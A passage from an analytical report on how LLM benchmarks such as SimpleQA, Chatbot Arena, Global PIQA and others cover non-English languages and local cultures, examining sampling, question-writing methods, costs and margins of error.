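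Zahra and colleagues also compare deficits by region. They report means of 1.60 for questions about the Global South outside Colombia, 0.83 for the Global North, and 0.66 for questions with no geographical reference. The last two means are below 1, the lowest total any question received, so the means seem to omit source accessibility. Their average, weighted by group size, is 0.82, close to the 0.78 left after subtracting source accessibility from the overall mean. The three groups add up to all 4,326 questions, so the Colombian questions must be in one of the last two groups.

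The rubric may largely explain the higher score for the Global South. About 342 questions scored a point on the rubric's Global South part, and 362 questions refer to the Global South. If these are mostly the same questions, that part alone could account for the whole 0.77-point gap between the Global South and the Global North. The two people also agreed least on that part.

### A comparison set built to score well

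Zahra and colleagues wrote 50 questions of their own to show that the rubric could give low deficits. They wrote ten each on oral traditions, the history of the Global South, non-Western science and mathematics, community knowledge, and contested or plural forms of knowledge. The mean deficit was 0.64, and 60% of the questions scored 0. They report that the difference from SimpleQA was about one standard deviation, which is usually considered large.

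The same people designed both the rubric and the questions, so a low score was to be expected. Most of the difference also comes from source accessibility, on which every SimpleQA question scored 1 and every comparison question scored 0. Without that part, the mean is 0.78 for SimpleQA and 0.64 for the comparison questions. With only 50 comparison questions, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.14 points.

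The set shows that people can write questions about oral traditions and non-Western science, but not that the questions would work as a benchmark, because Zahra and colleagues do not report testing any models on them. A test that accepts several accounts of an event would need a more elaborate answer key than SimpleQA's, written by people who know those accounts. Zahra and colleagues suggest that future work compare SimpleQA with a set from other researchers, such as CulturalBench.

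Culturally responsive evaluators normally also ask the affected communities what makes a good question. Zahra and colleagues say that validity requires this participation, but do not report consulting any community about their rubric or questions. Two of them grew up in Bangladesh and one in Taiwan. They acknowledge that a different rubric would have produced different findings.

### What the counts show

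The audit's counts are more reliable than its deficit scores because repeating the counts requires fewer judgments. Encyclopedic archives such as Wikipedia and Britannica are the main source for 72.8% of SimpleQA's questions and for 82.9% of those that ask for a date. These counts support the narrower claim that SimpleQA mostly tests facts found in encyclopedias.

Counts of sources depend on how the sources are categorized. Zahra and colleagues classify under 0.1% of the main sources as community or social ones, but that share would be much larger if it included Wikipedia, which volunteers write. They also sort the 15,401 source links into English Wikipedia (39.6%), other English-language archives (59.4%) and Wikipedia in other languages (1.0%). These shares add up to 100%, so no category covers non-English sites outside Wikipedia, such as a Spanish newspaper or a Colombian town's website.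 The researchers may have counted every site outside Wikipedia as English, so the true share of sources in other languages could be higher.

The count of places is more informative. Without the 128 questions about Colombia, SimpleQA has 234 questions about the Global South, or 5.41% of the original set. Excluding all 128 slightly understates its coverage because 11 of them are not about founding dates, but keeping those 11 would barely change the share.

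### The languages of Chatbot Arena

Zahra and colleagues also examined 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena to find out whose votes determine its rankings. English was used in 76.3% of the prompts and Chinese in 1.8%, compared with an estimated 25.9% and 19.4% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. They attribute the estimates for internet users to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but their reference list includes no publication from it.

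The sample accurately reflects the collection it came from. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) counts 777,453 English conversations in the full million (77.7%). But the collection is a poor guide to who decides the rankings. According to *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), it dates from April to August 2023, includes chats with a single model as well as comparisons, and contains no votes. Nearly half of the conversations were with one version of Vicuna, the website's default model, which its developers had built.

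More recent data contain much less English. LMArena (2025), as the platform was by then called, released conversations and votes from April to July 2025. Slightly more than half of the prompts collected after a redesign in May were in English, and the rest were in about a hundred other languages. Researchers were still using this release in September 2026. The share of English prompts was similar in other samples from the platform, at about 58% in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) and 56.4% in *Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that can search the web.

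English is still overrepresented compared with Zahra and colleagues' estimate for internet users, but internet users are only one possible comparison group. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English made up over half of ChatGPT's active users in June 2026. LMArena's share of English may be only slightly too high compared with people who already use chatbots, but the gap is much larger when the comparison is with everyone a chatbot might serve.

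The language of a prompt is also weak evidence of where a person comes from. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that people in Africa, Asia and Oceania used English with AI more than their countries' estimated English proficiency would suggest. A Nigerian student who asks about a local festival in English would count towards the English share. In *Search Arena*, only 18.7% of users were in the United States, 9.9% in Russia and 5.9% in Germany. Zahra and colleagues' conclusion that the rankings reflect "English-speaking early adopters" was reasonable for 2023, but a count of languages cannot show that those people shared a culture.

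The mix of languages can affect which model looks best. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, divided LMArena's votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model overall but did noticeably worse in some languages. The mixture of models with the best result in its weakest language group combined four models from four companies. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) used the 2025 release to compare 15 models and found three different winners across five language groups.

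Some of these differences may be due to chance, because most languages have far fewer votes than English. LMArena publishes separate rankings by language, so readers don't have to rely on the combined one. In the French ranking from December 2025, shown in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the first-place model had only 179 votes, and its margin of error allowed for any rank from 1st to 38th. A French company could use this ranking to rule out weak models, but not to choose among the best.

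### What SimpleQA claims to measure

The best defence of SimpleQA is that it was never meant to test oral history or contested knowledge. OpenAI describes its scope as a main limitation, since it measures factuality only for short questions with a single, verifiable answer. On this view, SimpleQA should not be marked down under the rubric's parts on single truth and oral knowledge for keeping to its stated purpose. Models need to get dates and names right, and a test with clear answers is a good way to check this.

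Zahra and colleagues accept that OpenAI is open about the narrow scope, but they object that people treat the scores as evidence of what a model knows in general. OpenAI's announcement encourages this, because it also presents SimpleQA as a measure of "the factuality of language models" and says that it covers a wide range of topics. Zahra and colleagues warn about schools and governments choosing AI systems based on such scores. That risk is plausible, but they do not document a case of it happening.

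The stated scope also does not explain the choice of places. Kenyan election results, the heights of Indonesian volcanoes and the winners of Brazilian football championships are all short, checkable facts. OpenAI could have included many more such questions without changing its rules. It could also report scores separately for each region, although the score for the Global South outside Colombia would rest on 234 questions. For a model that answered half of them correctly, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

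## Writing local questions for many languages and countries

People who know a place have to write the questions about it, so a benchmark in a hundred languages needs such writers for every language. Translating one set of questions is easier, and it makes scores comparable because every language gets the same items. But a translated set about melting butter and stacking boxes will not include a question about preparing cassava. A Lingala speaker in Central Africa could write that question, but it would have no counterpart in Finnish, and another Lingala speaker might have written about river transport instead.

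### How volunteers wrote Global PIQA

Global PIQA has local questions for 136 language varieties, counting dialects and second scripts separately. Each item describes a situation and offers two solutions, and the model must choose the right one. The format comes from PIQA, an English test of everyday physical knowledge. More than 350 people from over 65 countries contributed, and 146 groups supplied questions (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025).

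The organisers advertised on social media, a linguistics mailing list and the channels of research communities such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. They also contacted researchers directly, used personal connections and asked contributors to recruit others. Contributors were unpaid but could become co-authors. Each group had to supply at least 100 questions per language, with an initial deadline of three months. Most writers were researchers in language technology, which gave them a reason to do the work well, but they may know less about farming or factory work than many other speakers of their languages.

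Often a group was a single speaker who wrote all the questions in a language, as happened with Kazakh and with Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria. Some writers involved their families. The Peruvian group adapted things that relatives and friends had said, and a group working in Hindi, Marathi and Tamil read its questions aloud to parents, grandparents and younger relatives. Consulting relatives brings in other generations, but they often share the writer's region, religion and standard of living.

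An earlier version of the benchmark included questions from people at institutions under US sanctions. When major publication venues clarified that they could not review work with co-authors from those institutions, the organisers rebuilt the benchmark without their contributions.

### From 29,100 questions to 100 per variety

The groups submitted about 31,000 questions. The organisers removed about 2,000 that were too easy or off topic, such as programming problems, which left 29,100. Hindi and Yoruba had about 1,400 each, while many varieties had barely 100. To keep the larger sets from dominating, the organisers cut every variety to 100 questions.

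When a language variety had more questions than needed, they first dropped repeated prompts, questions whose two solutions differed greatly in length, and questions that shared more than half of their less common words with another question. They then sampled from the rest, taking culturally specific questions first and, among those, preferring ones written without a language model.

This selection raised the culturally specific share from 40.8% of the 29,100 questions to 59.9% of the final 13,600. The share in each variety depends partly on how many questions there were to choose from. It is 100% for Korean, which had more than 700 questions, and 6% for Sundanese, a language of Indonesia, which had 102.

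The labels are also rough. One organiser, a native English speaker, assigned most of them from machine translations. A question counted if it described a local holiday or custom, if its answer probably varied by region, or if it contained a word without a good English equivalent, such as the name of a dish. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that people could answer many of these questions without knowing the dish or custom, so the share that requires local knowledge is lower than 59.9%, but they do not estimate it.

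Some of the 136 sets contain translations of the same questions. One group adapted questions from Indian exam-preparation textbooks and translated them into twelve languages, and another group translated some of them into three more. Nine varieties, including Punjabi and Braj, have no other questions. Yet 17% of the Punjabi questions are labelled culturally specific, compared with 82% of the Braj ones. Because both sets come from the same source, this difference probably reflects the translations and labels more than the two cultures.

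Native speakers reviewed the final questions in 126 language varieties and changed 7.3% of them. In Malayalam, they replaced 22 of the 100 questions because those questions made no sense, even though every group had reported that a native speaker checked its questions.

### What the parallel set adds

Two native English speakers wrote another 109 questions with as few local references as possible. Models translated these into 131 varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations. The organisers dropped six questions because they were ambiguous in English or became so in translation. One was a simple physics question that depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. The organisers dropped two more questions from the Ekpeye version only because, according to its contributor, Ekpeye has no words for north,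 south, east and west.

The remaining 103 questions allow direct comparisons between languages, and they also help to explain low scores on the local questions. In Lingala, the best models score 92% on the parallel set and 72% on the local one, which suggests that they understand the language better than they know the everyday life of its speakers. The raw scores understate the difference, because the parallel questions have four options and the local ones have two. A standard adjustment for guessing is

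adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance is 25% with four options and 50% with two, so the adjusted scores for Lingala are 89% and 44%.

In the same comparison, the best models for Isoko, a Nigerian language, score 60% on the parallel set and 96% on the local one, or 47% and 92% after adjustment. Models are unlikely to have learned more about Isoko customs than about how boxes stack. The local questions were probably easier, or their wording gave away the answers. Likewise, a low local score in another language could mean only that its writers set harder questions.

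Manipuri, spoken in north-eastern India, has two sets of local questions in different scripts. The best models score 91% on the set in Bengali script, which consists of translated textbook questions, and 64% on the set in Meitei script, which native speakers wrote by hand. The gap may show that translated questions miss local knowledge, but it may also arise because models have probably seen much less text in Meitei script. Putting the same questions into both scripts would separate the two explanations, but the parallel set does not include Meitei script.

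### Scores and gaps between regions

Chang and colleagues tested models available in early 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some averaged over 90% on both sets. Of the tested models that anyone can download and run, Google's Gemma 4 31B did best, with 84.9% on the local questions and 82.4% on the parallel ones. On the parallel set, it averaged 88.1% for European languages and 60.5% for sub-Saharan African languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 100% in English but only 32% in Ekpeye, not much better than guessing.

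Regional averages depend on which languages the volunteers spoke. The parallel set has 16 varieties from sub-Saharan Africa. Taking the best model's score on each, the average is 84%. Leaving out four Nigerian languages (Ekpeye, Idoma, Isoko and Urhobo) raises it to 95%, so these four account for most of the best models' remaining gap in Africa. Models do well in Swahili, at 98%, but they may do as badly in many small African languages for which nobody volunteered as they do in Ekpeye.

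Most of the local sets are now too easy to separate the best models. On 124 of the 136 local sets, the best model for that variety scores at least 90%. Fifteen people who answered questions in 12 of the varieties averaged 95.1%. Chang and colleagues argue that the benchmark remains useful for smaller open models and for languages with little text online, which is reasonable given the scores above.

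### How much 100 questions can show

With n independent questions and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy of 80% on 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 percentage points. If the same model scores 90% in another language, the margin on the ten-point difference is also about ten points, so chance could nearly explain it. Adjusting for guessing widens the margin. With two answer options, an accuracy of 80% becomes an adjusted score of 60%, with a margin of about ±16 points.

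If the same person wrote many of the questions, the margin of error is wider still. The next table applies the formula for the effective number of items to 100 questions at 80% accuracy. It uses an invented correlation of 0.05 between a model's results on two questions by the same writer.

| Writers | Questions each | Effective number of questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 17 | ±19 points |
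| 5 | 20 | 51 | ±11 points |
| 20 | 5 | 83 | ±9 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±8 points |

The first row describes sets like the Ekpeye one, which have a single writer. Researchers can't estimate the correlation from such a set because they have no second writer to compare with.

The margin of error shrinks slowly as a question set grows. At 80% accuracy, a margin of ±5 points requires about 250 independent questions, and ±3 points requires about 680. Writing 680 questions for each of 136 varieties would mean more than 92,000 in total. Averages over all the varieties are much more precise. With 13,600 independent questions, the margin would be below one point, although repeated questions and shared writers make the actual margin larger. Global PIQA is therefore much better for comparing two models overall than for measuring how well a model does in one language.

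### Letting models draft the questions

Sixteen of the groups had language models draft questions, which people then filtered and edited. Two of these groups reported how many they kept. An Indonesian group kept 14.6% of GPT-4o's drafts after removing near-duplicates, ambiguous questions and other faults. A Japanese group kept 22.0% of the new questions ChatGPT wrote (66 of 300) and 24.1% of those it adapted from the English PIQA (35 of 145).

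Low acceptance rates can cancel out the time saved by having a model draft questions. If a reviewer needs two minutes per draft and keeps 14.6% of them, each accepted question takes nearly 14 minutes, or about nine if the reviewer keeps 22%. Many people could write a question by hand in that time. These drafts date from 2025, and newer models may well do better. But faster drafting doesn't widen the range of topics, since a model that associates Indonesia with a few dishes and festivals could produce hundreds of acceptable questions about them.

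*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines hand-written and automatically generated office tasks to test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It covers eight settings in seven languages, with separate settings for the US and Britain. For each setting, people invented 20 characters with jobs and home towns, and wrote 80 tasks for them. An automated pipeline then added 30 characters and 150 to 180 tasks. Forty local residents per setting, paid £12 an hour, judged whether the tasks suited the character and the place, and whether the files looked realistic. The final benchmark has 200 tasks per setting, so at least 60% of them began as automated drafts.

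Ranaldi and colleagues kept between 77% and 87% of the candidate tasks for the benchmark, including the human-written ones. The two Global PIQA groups kept far fewer, but the figures aren't comparable because Ranaldi and colleagues revised faulty tasks when they could, and a second reviewer checked only a quarter of the candidates. An office task may also be easier to draft than a question about local life with one clear answer.

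The tasks test some local knowledge. In a French one, the agent must email the amount of a travel claim, and "42,56" passes while "42.56" fails because French uses a decimal comma. In a sample of failed attempts, conventions from the wrong country accounted for 21.4% of failures outside English and 6.8% in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 58.4% of the American tasks and 38.6% of the Chinese ones without altering files it should have left alone. Ranaldi and colleagues matched the settings on their mix of topics, tools and solution lengths, but each setting has its own tasks, and they caution that differences between the tasks may explain part of such a gap.

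### Exams

Exams offer many more questions than volunteers can write. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages. The exams range from school history to driving licences. About 60% of the questions were newly gathered, and native speakers checked these against the original documents. The rest came from existing benchmarks.

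By Romanou and colleagues' count, 34.4% of the questions require no regional knowledge, 18.8% concern local laws and procedures, and 16.4% concern culture or history. The other 30.4% are a catch-all group of questions whose answers may depend on the region, such as those about business practices. They labelled whole exams rather than individual questions, so a question about Napoleon in a Greek history exam would probably count as Greek cultural knowledge.

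Running GPT-4o on the full collection cost more than $1,000, so there is also a smaller version with at most 550 questions per language, 500 of them from subjects that involve regional knowledge. At 80% accuracy, 550 questions give a margin of error of about ±3 points. Exams are a good source of questions about law and school subjects, but they don't cover everyday customs, such as what a family eats on a birthday.

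### Forums and paid writers

The costs of CaLMQA suggest that the questions themselves can be cheap. Arora and colleagues paid $1,427 for their forum questions, or $1.55 each including an answer. The hired writers' questions cost $1.52 each without answers. An answer in Kirundi cost another $2, and they did not buy answers in the other eleven languages with hired writers. If a question has no reference answer, native speakers have to judge each model's reply, which can soon cost more than the questions did.

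Translation was only slightly cheaper than new writing. Translating a comparison set of 51 general questions into Balochi, Fijian and Kirundi cost $30 per language, or 59 cents a question, while the hired writers received between 65 cents and $1 for each new question. These figures exclude the researchers' time, and recruiting a Fijian speaker may be more difficult than covering the fee.

Forum questions were also longer than hired writers' questions, averaging 254 bytes of text compared with 75, mainly because people on forums explain their circumstances. A gap in results between Japanese, which has forum questions, and Wolof, which has hired writers' questions, could therefore be partly due to how much context the questions give.

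### Local questions with English versions

Translating local questions into English, rather than English questions into other languages, keeps the local subject and still allows a comparison between languages. For *MultiNRC*, Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025) had native speakers write 1,055 reasoning questions in French, Spanish and Chinese. Native speakers then translated into English the 580 questions about customs or mathematics with a cultural element. Riddles and questions about grammar were left out because they rarely translate well.

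Models scored higher on the mathematical questions when these were asked in English, by 19.1 points for the Spanish questions, 12.5 for the Chinese and 1.0 for the French. For questions about customs, switching to English changed scores by between a loss of 5.0 points for the French questions and a gain of 3.5 for the Spanish. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that models retrieve the facts behind the mathematical questions more easily in English, but that they often lack information about the customs in any language.

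The way they chose questions may account for some of the gain. They kept a question only if at least three of five models failed it in the original language, and applied no such test to the English version. Some of those failures would have been chance errors that did not recur. But they chose the questions about customs the same way, and scores on those barely changed, so selection probably explains only part of the improvement in mathematics.

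The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, scored 49% on the 1,055 questions in mid-2025, with a margin of error of about ±3 points. Results for a single language and category are less precise because they rest on far fewer questions. For example, o3-pro scored 57.1% on the 77 French mathematical questions, with a margin of error of about ±11 points.

Native writers and two rounds of review did not guarantee that each question had only one correct answer. One question asks for flight dates for a trip to Cancún that includes Candlemas, on Monday 2 February 2026, and two full weekends at the beach. The accepted answer is 30 January to 9 February, but flying out on 23 January and home on 3 February would also satisfy the request.

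### Questions from experts

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. A group of 261 experts, including a Telugu screenwriter, a Punjabi composer and a chess grandmaster, wrote and reviewed the questions. For each question, experts also wrote an ideal answer and a list of weighted criteria, and a model checks replies against the list. This format allows longer and more nuanced answers than a choice between two solutions.

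Experts can ask about things that few other people know well, but their questions may not reflect everyday life. The subsets are also small, with about 190 questions per language and about 19 for each combination of language and subject.

OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed, and notes that this may put its models at a disadvantage against others. It also warns against using the scores to rank languages, because each language has different questions. It plans instead to track how its models improve over time, because successive models answer the same questions.

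### How the methods compare

| Method and example | Local fit | Cost | Comparability across languages | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated general questions (Global PIQA, parallel) | Low by design | Machine translation plus correction by volunteers | Good | 131 varieties, 103 questions each |
| Volunteer researchers (Global PIQA, local) | Often good, but uneven | Unpaid work in return for authorship | Poor | 136 varieties, 100 each |
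| Exams (INCLUDE) | Good for law and school subjects | Extraction and checking | Limited, because exams differ | 44 languages, up to 550 each in the smaller version |
| Web forums (CaLMQA) | Good for forum users' concerns | $1.55 per question with an answer | Poor | 11 languages, 75 to 102 each |
| Hired native speakers (CaLMQA) | Depends on one to three people | $1.52 per question without an answer | Poor | 12 languages, 10 to 75 each |
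| Native writers plus English versions (MultiNRC) | Good, but mostly puzzles | Writing, two reviews and translation | Good with English, for 580 questions | 3 languages, 325 to 392 each |
| Experts (IndQA) | Good for specialist subjects | 261 experts; cost not published | Poor | 12 languages, about 190 each |
| Human examples, automated drafts, local review (WorldBench) | Good for office conventions | Reviewers at £12 an hour | Partial, through matched task types | 8 settings, 200 each |

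For a single country, combining exams with hired writers looks best, because exams provide many questions cheaply and the writers can cover home life. For a hundred languages, volunteers may be the only realistic source, because most of those languages lack usable exams or active forums.

### More writers and limits on each one

Limiting how many questions each person can write increases the number of writers needed. CulturalBench allowed at most seven questions per writer. At that limit, 100 questions require 15 writers, and 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties would require 2,040. Global PIQA had just over 350 contributors, enough for about 23 varieties under the same limit.

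If only three speakers of a language are available, limiting each writer to seven questions would leave 21. Accepting all 100 questions and reporting a wide margin of error would be better. For French or Hindi, where writers are easy to find, there is little excuse for omitting the limit.

### Topic quotas

Topic quotas add little work if organisers announce them before writing begins. They balance the topics in the total score but don't make the score on each topic reliable. If 100 questions cover ten topics equally, each topic has only ten questions, and an accuracy of 80% on one topic has a margin of error of about ±25 points.

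Identical quotas everywhere also impose one list of subjects on every culture, and Branco and colleagues make the same objection to fact-collecting tests. As a compromise, organisers could set the topics for perhaps two-thirds of the questions and let writers choose the rest. Comparing the two parts would show which subjects the organisers' list had left out.

### A shared core with local modules

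A benchmark could give every language the same core of general questions and add a module of local questions for each. Global PIQA's two sets come close to this design. Researchers could use the core to compare performance across languages and each module to compare models within one language, which is fair because the models all answer the same questions.

Comparing scores on the two parts can show whether a model has specifically local knowledge. Suppose model A beats model B by 2 points on the core and by 15 on the Lingala module. Both models answered the same Lingala questions, so the difficulty of those questions can't easily explain A's larger lead there. A probably knows more about Lingala speakers' lives. With 100 questions in each part, the 13-point difference between the leads would have a margin of error of around ±11 points if exactly one model was right on 10 core questions and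 25 local ones. The design therefore works best with local modules of several hundred questions. It also works best when questions in both parts have the same number of answer options.

### Publishing writers' backgrounds

Readers can judge a question set better if they know who wrote it. Global PIQA gives every question a group number and describes each group's methods. The Albanian writers, for example, say that they mainly live outside the Albanian-speaking region and that this may have affected their choice of topics. Chang and colleagues don't say which authors belonged to which group, because some did not want strangers asking them for help with their language.

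Organisers could publish each writer's age band, region and occupation alongside an anonymous number, but in a small community those details could identify someone. If only one person wrote the Ekpeye questions, even a broad occupation might be enough to identify them. Publishing backgrounds can also reveal that the writers come from a narrow group, but it doesn't broaden the group.

### Reweighting

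Reweighting is the easiest fix because it requires no new questions, and evaluators can apply it to languages as well as topics. Global PIQA's averages give Ekpeye the same weight as Swahili. Weighting languages by number of speakers would bring the averages closer to what a typical person in the region would experience, but it would also almost hide the failure in Ekpeye, so evaluators should publish each language's score alongside any weighted average.

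Reweighting scores cannot make up for a topic that has no questions. If a set has none on funerals, evaluators could give the weight meant for funerals to questions about weddings, but that would assume that a model does as well on one topic as on the other. The same applies to missing languages. All of Global PIQA's varieties from North and South America are European languages, so reweighting its scores cannot show how well a model handles Quechua or Guaraní. People who speak those languages have to write questions in them.
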